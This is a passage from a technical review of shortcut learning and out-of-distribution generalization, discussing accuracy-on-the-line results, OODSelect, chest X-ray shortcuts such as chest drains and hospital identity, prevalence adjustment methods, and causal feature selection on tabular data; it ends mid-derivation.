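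On the same dataset, source and target accuracy can rise together across one set of models and trade off across another. Across 944 models for Camelyon17, the correlation between transformed source and target accuracy was 0.99 for one held-out hospital and 0.80 for another. These models ranged from small networks without pretraining to large pretrained ones, and a much better network tends to be more accurate at every hospital. Teney and colleagues compared models that shared one feature extractor, so the remaining differences came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

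A developer choosing among a few good candidates is closer to the second situation. If the correlation across all models is R, the spread of target accuracies among models with the same source accuracy is about √(1 − R²) times the overall spread, on the transformed scale. This is 31% for R = 0.95 and 60% for R = 0.80. A strong linear trend therefore helps the developer reject poor models but is little help in choosing among the good ones.

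The line can also be used to estimate target accuracy without target labels. Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Liang and colleagues confirmed this for datasets without a spurious correlation, but when there was one, the method overestimated target accuracy, probably because models that share a shortcut make the same errors and therefore agree.

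### Benchmarks that do not reverse the shortcut

Some researchers took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line reflects how researchers chose the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a change of distribution reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Because most of the leading benchmarks they audited show the line, they conclude that these benchmarks do not test what their designers intended.

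In Colored MNIST, for example, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor in any target where it is right more often than that. If a benchmark only weakens the shortcut, from 90% accuracy in the source to 80% in the target, models that rely more on colour will be more accurate on both, and source and target accuracy will rise together across models.

This reply makes the line weaker evidence that shortcuts are absent, but it does not show that reversals are common. Many of these benchmarks use real differences between hospitals, cameras or years. If such differences seldom reverse a shortcut's correlation with the label, a developer whose target setting differs in similar ways may lose little accuracy by using the shortcut. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic,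 that change the usual associations in the data.

### OODSelect: subsets where the line reverses

A second reply, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), accepts the benchmarks but points out that a target set can contain different kinds of cases. Suppose each additional point of source accuracy comes with one more point of accuracy on 70% of the target examples and one point less on the other 30%. Overall target accuracy then rises by 0.4 points, and the models form a perfect upward line even though those with higher source accuracy do worse on 30% of the examples.

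Their method, OODSelect, searches for such cases without any group labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source, and measure each one's source accuracy.
2. Record which target examples each model gets right.
3. Fix a number S, and search for the S target examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with source accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

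There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where the second term keeps the total weight near S. Of the models, 60% guide the search, 20% serve to choose its settings and 20% provide the final result.

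For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| Target set | Models | Subset, share of target set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
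| CivilComments | 710 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 4,200 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 2,980 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset covers more than half of its target set. Salaudeen and colleagues state that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for the PACS and hospital 5 subsets. A few unusual models probably produced the negative correlation in those two cases. For hospital 5, the largest subset with a clearly negative rank correlation has 15,000 images, or 10% of the set.

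In Terra Incognita, the method tended to select infrared images and images of partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out daylight photographs with the bobcat in the centre. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that daylight is a shortcut that fails on the selected images.

### Could the search produce the result by itself?

With two models, there is nearly always a subset of the test examples on which the worse model does better. Unless the better model is right everywhere the worse one is, there are examples that only the worse one gets right, and on these it scores 100% and the better one 0%. A search over thousands of examples could select many that the worse models got right by chance, so a negative correlation among the models used in the search would prove little.

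The correlations in the table come from held-out models, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of particular models. It also persisted, though more weakly, when the held-out models came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation of the full set, so small sample size does not explain the reversal either.

Testing new models on the same examples that the search selected cannot establish that the subset is a recognizable kind of case. That would require a description that also picks out new examples with the same reversal. For the chest X-rays, the subset differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the frequency of some conditions, but the differences could be small. For example, one category of pleural condition had a frequency of 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set. For the photograph datasets,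 automatically generated descriptions such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions" were not consistent enough to determine whether the subsets were recognizable kinds of case.

The size of a subset can also mislead, because a few examples can make the correlation negative across a large subset. Examples that every model gets right shift all accuracies by the same amount, so they hardly affect the correlation, and the search can include them freely. Suppose a target set has 100 examples. All models get 60 of them right, accuracy on 30 rises with source accuracy, and accuracy on the other 10 falls at the same rate. The 60, the 10 and any 9 of the 30 form a subset of 79 examples with a negative correlation, although accuracy falls with source accuracy on only 10 of them. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that a shortcut harms the better models on 77% of patients.

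A reversal can have causes other than a shortcut. If an example in a two-class task is mislabeled, accurate models will usually disagree with its label, and poor models will match it more often. To separate shortcuts from general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models misclassify most often. The correlation on these most misclassified examples was usually near zero, partly because hardly any model got any of them right in the smaller sets. In some larger sets it was clearly negative, down to −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5, so difficulty or faulty labels may contribute to the reversal there.

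Another test provides evidence against faulty labels as the main cause of the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues evaluated models that match images to text and had no specific training on the source data. For these models, accuracy on the source and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels caused the reversal, the image-text models with higher source accuracy should also have done worse on the subsets. The reversal more likely comes from something the other models learned from the source data. The test is not decisive, because the image-text models may have seen these public datasets during training.

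Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of averaging over different cases, but in the published version they changed this to "can be", which fits the evidence better. The weaker wording also leaves room for the view, which they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps across the whole target. If a developer's cases have the same mix as the benchmark, the model with the higher source accuracy is usually still the better choice on average. Salaudeen and colleagues object that an association, such as one between occupation and gender, can hold in both source and target and improve the average while the model fails the people who do not fit it.

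## Chest X-rays: shortcuts in hospital data

Shortcuts in hospital data come from ordinary medical care, unlike those in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, which researchers built on purpose. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

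### The treatment as a shortcut

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* examined a network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

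The paper measures performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its predictions of pneumothorax were right 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% of the time for cases without one.

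If positive cases with and without drains are compared against the same negatives, the overall AUC is the weighted average of their two AUCs, just as overall accuracy is a weighted average. With drains in 80% of positive cases, the overall AUC would be 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the paper may have used different negatives for each group. The AUC of 0.77 for cases without drains is the relevant figure in an emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain yet.

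Doctors have already diagnosed the patients who have drains, and a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless. Patients without drains still need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The shortcut therefore works best on the patients for whom the model is least useful, and an average that counts all patients equally does not show this.

Testing the model at other hospitals may not reveal the problem either. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out that a model relying on common medical practice may generalize well and still have little clinical value. Doctors everywhere use drains, so a method such as IRM, which rejects correlations that differ between hospitals, might not reject this one.

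### Which hospital took the X-ray

In their own experiments, Zech and colleagues studied a shortcut that does differ between hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and tested all three on new patients. The table gives AUC.

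| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

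The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it is no better than a network trained there alone. Its advantage comes from comparing patients across hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the cases without pneumonia come from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, and not the X-ray, has an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, or about 0.86, when ties count as half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

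The pooled test set made the network look better than it was, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't show that pooling harmed the network. Its AUC in Indiana is the highest of the three, although the difference could be due to chance.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

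| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on new patients from those hospitals. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but all four unbalanced sets gave a lower AUC there than the balanced one.

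Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and these differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

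A model for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified, without error, whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department).

### When the hospital is real evidence

When a disease is more common at one hospital than another, the hospital is evidence about whether a patient has it. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow that is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the image are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, so the shadow raises them to 5.2, a probability of 84%. At NIH, the same shadow raises the odds from 0.012 to 0.12, a probability of 11%. A model that ignored the hospital would give the same probability for this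 X-ray at both, but the correct probability differs, so the model would be wrong at one or both.

If the prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai then falls to 5%, the right probability for the same shadow is 34%, but the model still gives 84%. Colour in Colored MNIST misleads for the same reason when its reliability changes. The model has not learned the prevalence at a third hospital, so its probabilities there may depend on whether an image looks more like one from Mount Sinai or one from NIH.

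The difference in prevalence may come partly from labelling. More pneumonia is to be expected at Mount Sinai, because most of its images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to move. But its labelling system also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. To that extent, knowing the hospital helps a model predict the label without helping it detect pneumonia.

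Later work confirms that performance can fall at new sites. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) in external tests, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared methods designed to find invariant features, including IRM and group DRO, with ERM on chest X-rays from four sites and found no consistent, significant gain.

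### Age, race and sex as shortcuts

After their paper *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied shortcuts based on patient demographics in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs (effusion), an enlarged heart or "no finding".

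For each attribute, the researchers compared groups by the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, this was the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed. For "no finding", it was the share of sick patients the model labeled healthy. They call the difference in this rate between two groups the fairness gap. Among ERM models, the gap reached 30 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults.

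They also froze each model's features and fitted a new last layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex. Models whose features revealed more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a correlation does not prove that the models *used* the information.

Removing the shortcut worked well at the original hospital. ERM models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between age groups. Group DRO and DANN both closed the gap with a similar AUC. DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot identify the patient's group from them.

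For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a test catches 80% of sick patients and clears 80% of healthy ones in both groups. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second are sick, a positive result means an 80% chance of disease in the first group but only 50% in the second. A doctor who reads the result the same way for everyone will overtreat the second group or undertreat the first.

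The improvement often failed to carry over to new sites. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, much as accuracy on the line would predict, but fairness was less consistent. The correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, 5 had a negative correlation and 3 had a weak positive one.

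A model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" on chest X-rays wrongly classified almost the same share of sick men and sick women as healthy at that site. When the same model was used in Boston, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Removal can still be useful. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features encoded the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN had the smallest average gap of the methods tested. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the evidence, since they appear to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and the researchers could have made them smaller by drawing more. The averages still suggest that a developer who wants a model to be fair at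 new sites should check how much it encodes about the attribute as well as its gap at the original site.

### Adjusting to a new prevalence

The alternative to removal is to keep the shortcut and correct for the change in prevalence. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, do this with a method called test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA). They train a classifier to predict the disease y and the attribute z together, so with effusion and sex there are four possible answers. For an X-ray x from the target, they then replace the source shares of these four groups with the target shares:

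$$p_{\text{target}}(y,z \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{source}}(y,z \mid x)}{p_{\text{source}}(y,z)}\; p_{\text{target}}(y,z).$$

Adding up the results over z gives the probability of disease.

The target shares are unknown, so TTLSA estimates them from unlabelled X-rays. It starts with the source shares, applies the formula to every image, averages the resulting probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. Suppose 95% of men in the source have an effusion and 30% in the target do. For a man whose lungs give no evidence either way, an unadapted model outputs a 95% probability of effusion and an adapted one outputs 30%.

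Sun and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays from Stanford. They selected training images so that sex predicted effusion 95% of the time, then evaluated the models on 21 target sets in which the correlation between sex and effusion varied. ERM's AUC fell steadily as the target correlation moved away from the one in training. Models trained on balanced groups had nearly the same AUC on every target. TTLSA matched them where sex and effusion were unrelated and did better as the correlation grew in either direction. This is expected if a model can use sex to predict effusion even when the correlation is reversed.

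TTLSA assumes a subpopulation shift. A new scanner breaks this assumption, and Sun and colleagues do not expect the method to help in such cases. The method is better suited to a known hospital whose patients have changed than to a new hospital.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. An ERM model learns a separate prevalence for patients with and without drains. They recalibrate both groups to one shared prevalence π*, which changes the odds of disease in group g from the model's original odds to

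$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^{*}/(1-\pi^{*})}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)},$$

where π_g is the group's prevalence in the training data. If 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without had a pneumothorax, recalibrating to 50% divides the odds by 3 for the first group and multiplies them by 3 for the second. The choice of π* makes no difference to the ranking. Unlike TTLSA, this method doesn't adapt to the target's actual prevalences. It cancels the advantage that a drain gives, so in effect it removes the shortcut after training.

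They tested a network on CheXpert images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and separately on images where it didn't. Before recalibration, the AUCs were 0.995 and 0.23, so on the second set the network mostly ranked healthy lungs with drains above collapsed lungs without them. After recalibration, both were 0.73. Kina and Petersen write that recalibration raised both figures, but the first one fell. Much of the 0.995 came from detecting drains, so 0.73 is a better estimate of how well the network detects the disease.

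DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, reached AUCs of 0.81 and 0.45 on the same two sets. The test set had only 100 images, so an AUC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. For one of the large pretrained networks tested, recalibration changed the AUCs from 0.89 and 0.57 to 0.76 and 0.87, which suggests that it overcorrected.

| Method | Labels needed to build it | Needed when in use |
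|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or DANN | disease and attribute for the training images | only the X-ray |
| TTLSA | disease and attribute for source images | a batch of unlabelled X-rays from the target |
| Recalibration to a shared prevalence | disease and drain status for validation images | each patient's drain status |

The better approach depends on whether the shortcut is useful to the doctor. On a ward where most patients with a pneumothorax have drains, TTLSA would let the model rely on drains. Its AUC would probably rise without making the model more useful to the doctor, so cancelling the drain's influence makes more sense. But adjusting for a seasonal rise in pneumonia at one hospital does make sense, because ignoring it would make the probabilities wrong for every patient.

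### When the attribute is race or sex

Adaptation is harder to defend when the attribute is race or sex. Two patients with identical lungs can then get different probabilities because one is a man and the other a woman. Sun and colleagues accept that using these attributes may be forbidden and that there are valid reasons to avoid it altogether. But they argue that people often demand equal treatment because they want models to work well in different populations, and adaptation can help with that.

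Their own results on CelebA show the danger. A model trained to treat the groups equally classified 84.7% of blond men correctly before adaptation, but only 51.3% after adapting to a target where blond men were still rare. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, rose from about 93% to 95%.

Bad labels strengthen the objection. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the recorded prevalence for that group is too low, and a model that uses it will keep missing cases. Sun and colleagues warn that adaptation can pick up such biases when label quality differs between sites.

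Removal isn't always right either. Sex is a cause of breast cancer risk, and Yang and colleagues argue that a model should depend on it as much as the true causal effect justifies. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and the size of that effect can vary by place and period. Yang and colleagues let those who deploy the model decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes.

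### Balancing the wrong groups

A model can perform differently for men and women because of a shortcut other than sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Other researchers had tried and failed to close the gap by rebalancing the numbers of men and women and by altering the parts of the images that differ by sex. The gap arose because the model was using chest drains and electrocardiogram wires to predict disease, and men and women had these at different rates. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the gap disappeared.

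Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, including CheXpert with effusion as the label and a pacemaker as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, and for half of each in the test set. They then applied four methods, including group DRO and resampling, with different definitions of the groups. The table averages the results of group DRO and resampling. (In the other datasets, another attribute, such as smiling, takes the place of sex.)

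| Groups used for mitigation | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, sex and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by sex did not reduce the gap between the sexes, but balancing by the shortcut and the label halved it. Balancing by sex didn't help because, whatever weight each sex gets, the shortcut still matches the label in between 80% and 95% of the weighted training data, so the model keeps learning it. Only groups that separate matching from non-matching images can bring that share down to 50%. Across the four datasets, the closer a grouping could bring the training data to the test distribution, the better the model did, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

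Group DRO and resampling lost little performance when up to 10% of the labels for the shortcut groups were wrong. Training with random groups generally did worse than ERM, so a developer who has no idea what causes the gap may do better to stay with ERM. These conclusions come from data with one known shortcut that disappears in the target data, and the methods may work differently on gaps with other causes.

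Finding the cause is difficult because hospital records often do not list it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about unrecorded differences in image quality. Clustering a network's features is one way to search without records. In the pneumothorax study, it produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. Drains were easy to find this way because the network had learned to rely on them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* gives a reason to doubt that clustering will work in general, which is that training encourages networks to discard the variations in image acquisition that a search would need to find.

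## Tabular data: causal features against all features

In a table of survey answers or hospital records, every feature is a named column, so a researcher can look up whether it is known to affect the outcome. A chest X-ray has no such list of features, and researchers often discover a shortcut only after a model has failed. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses tabular data to test the common assumption that a model restricted to causes of the label generalizes better to a new population than a model that uses every column.

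### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

Nastl and Hardt collected 16 two-class tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Each task divides naturally into source and target, as in these six examples.

| Task | Label to predict | Source | Target | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
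|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | income above $56,000 | rest of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | person is unemployed | other education levels | no high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | person voted for president | rest of the US | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | person has a diagnosis | white respondents | other respondents | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| ASSISTments | pupil's first answer is right | about 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |
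| Poverty | income at least 3 times the poverty line | US citizens | non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly affect the label, including those that the label may affect in turn. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Five tasks have some *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the label. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice.

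For each feature set, the researchers trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees (which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones), neural networks, group DRO and IRM. They tried 50 settings for each kind and selected models by their accuracy on held-out source data, without using target data. The main comparison included about 42,000 models.

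### Predicting income in New England

The income task uses US census data on employed adults. Its 23 features fall into these categories:

- *Causal:* age, sex, race and place of birth.
- *Arguably causal:* these four, plus state of residence, English ability, recent childbirth, citizenship, education, occupation, type of employer, hours per week, weeks per year, and whether the person worked or was laid off last week.
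- *Anti-causal:* insurance bought directly from an insurer, Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and looking for work.
- *Other:* marital status, insurance through an employer, Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65), position in the household, and survey year.

Education is only arguably causal because a person's income also affects whether they can pay for college.

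*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tuned neural network on this task was right for 82.9% of people in the source and 81.5% in New England. IRM was right for 67.9% and 60.2%. Each IRM figure was the same in all five runs, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer, presumably "below $56,000".

A model that always gives the same answer loses 7.7 points here because high incomes are more common in New England, while the network lost 1.5 points. So even without shortcut features, a model with too little information can have a larger drop than one that uses many features.

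### All features won in both source and target

Models trained on all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both source and target on all 16 tasks. The arguably causal set matched or beat the causal set on every task.

Causal features did not reduce the drop between source and target either. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only for predicting deaths in hospital, because those models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome.

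Reddy and colleagues reused the sorting on a smaller group of tasks. Each cell gives the average accuracy in the source, then in the target. The V-REx method penalizes differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
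| Group DRO | 80.9% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 73.5% | 78.4% / 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4% / 56.6% | 62.3% / 63.5% | 59.7% / 63.1% |

Every method did better in the target with all features than with causal features alone. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, so the evidence against that set is weaker. These averages come from randomly chosen settings without tuning, so small differences may not be meaningful.

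### Robustness checks and causal methods

Experts can misclassify a feature, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing one feature at a time from the causal set, and after adding one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. These checks and the tests of anti-causal features and causal discovery below used about 460,000 more models in total.

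Almost no smaller feature set was more accurate in the target than the full set. The exceptions were all in ASSISTments, an online learning tool. Every random subset that did better there lacked the column for the skill a question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so the one feature worth removing was a causal feature. The mix of skills differed greatly between the source and target schools.

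Random subsets work well for finding a single harmful feature, because many of them leave it out. They are less informative if a model has to drop several features at once. The income task has about 8 million possible subsets, and a random subset that omits five harmful features will usually lack many useful ones too.

Eight tasks had enough source environments to train IRM, V-REx and three similar methods that look for invariance automatically. None of these methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

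Causal discovery algorithms, which are designed to infer causes from patterns in the data, usually returned none. The PC algorithm, a standard method, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. It classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

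### Why non-causal features can help

Some non-causal features have a stable relation to the label. In the income task, target accuracy fell significantly when Nastl and Hardt removed marital status or employer insurance. Employer insurance indicates something about a person's job, probably in New England as well as elsewhere.

A small example shows how stable such a feature has to be. Suppose high and low incomes are equally common and are labelled +1 and −1. In the source, a causal feature and a non-causal feature each equal the label plus independent noise of variance 1. The best rule using both features predicts the sign of their sum. In the target, the label's contribution to either feature may shrink or reverse.

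| Change in the target | Causal feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Non-causal link at half strength | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Non-causal link gone | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Non-causal link reversed | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Causal link at half strength | 69.1% | 85.6% |

The model with both features is more accurate than the causal-only model as long as the causal link doesn't change and the non-causal link keeps more than 41% of its strength. When the non-causal link falls to half strength, the model with both features loses 6.5 points but is still more accurate. In the last row, it also has the smaller drop.

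The causal link can weaken, as in that row, when the table omits other causes. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable Z that affects both the features X and the label Y. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, express the problem as an average over its possible values:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X).$$

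P(Y | X) changes when some values of Z become more or less common, even if P(Y | X, z) stays the same. For food stamps, Z could be a state's eligibility rules.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a hidden confounder U with X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise. If U stays fixed, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. But X averages −0.6 and Y averages 3.4 in an environment where U averages −2, while X averages 0.6 and Y averages −3.4 where U averages 2. A regression on X alone therefore gives X a negative coefficient, although X has a positive causal effect on Y. Adding columns that U affects but that do not affect Y reduced the error in new environments.

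Features caused by the label, called anti-causal features, can also be informative. In Nastl and Hardt's five tasks with such features, using them alone did no better in the source domain than predicting the same label for everyone, but adding them to the arguably causal features improved accuracy in the target domain in all five.

When a label is rare, a feature that is useless alone can help in combination with others. Suppose one person in eight has diabetes, so the odds are 1 to 7. If high blood pressure triples the odds, they are 3 to 7, and the best guess is still "no diabetes". If obesity independently triples them again, they are 9 to 7, and the best guess becomes "diabetes".

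Finally, the shifts may be too mild for non-causal features to hurt performance. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong and confined to the anti-causal features. They also note that if each domain is a reweighting of the others, the best predictor in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but weights that also depend on the label can change the best predictor, as in Colored MNIST.

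### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that Nastl and Hardt's experiments did not test the theory. Causal features should generalize because their relation to the label stays the same across domains. Nastl and Hardt did not check this before choosing the features, but they measured it afterwards for each feature and published the plots in an appendix.

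Machlanski and colleagues examined these plots for income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where causal features did worst compared with all features. The relation to the label changed most for many features in the causal and arguably causal sets, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulty seeing for health coverage. It hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were sorted incorrectly or that there were hidden confounders.

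The relation between one cause and the label can also change when a different, *recorded* cause becomes more common. Suppose people from a certain birthplace have an 80% chance of a high income with a degree and 40% without one, in every region. Their overall chance is 70% in a region where three quarters of them have degrees, and 50% where a quarter do. The relation between birthplace and income therefore differs between the two regions, even though people with the same birthplace and education have the same chance of a high income in both. A plot of single features cannot distinguish this case from one where a cause is missing from the data.

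The reply includes a simulation in which a causal feature x and a set of other features r determine the label:

$$y = a\,x + s\,(b \cdot r) + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The constant s is 1 in the source. If x and r are independent and average zero, and b·r has variance v, the mean squared errors in the target are

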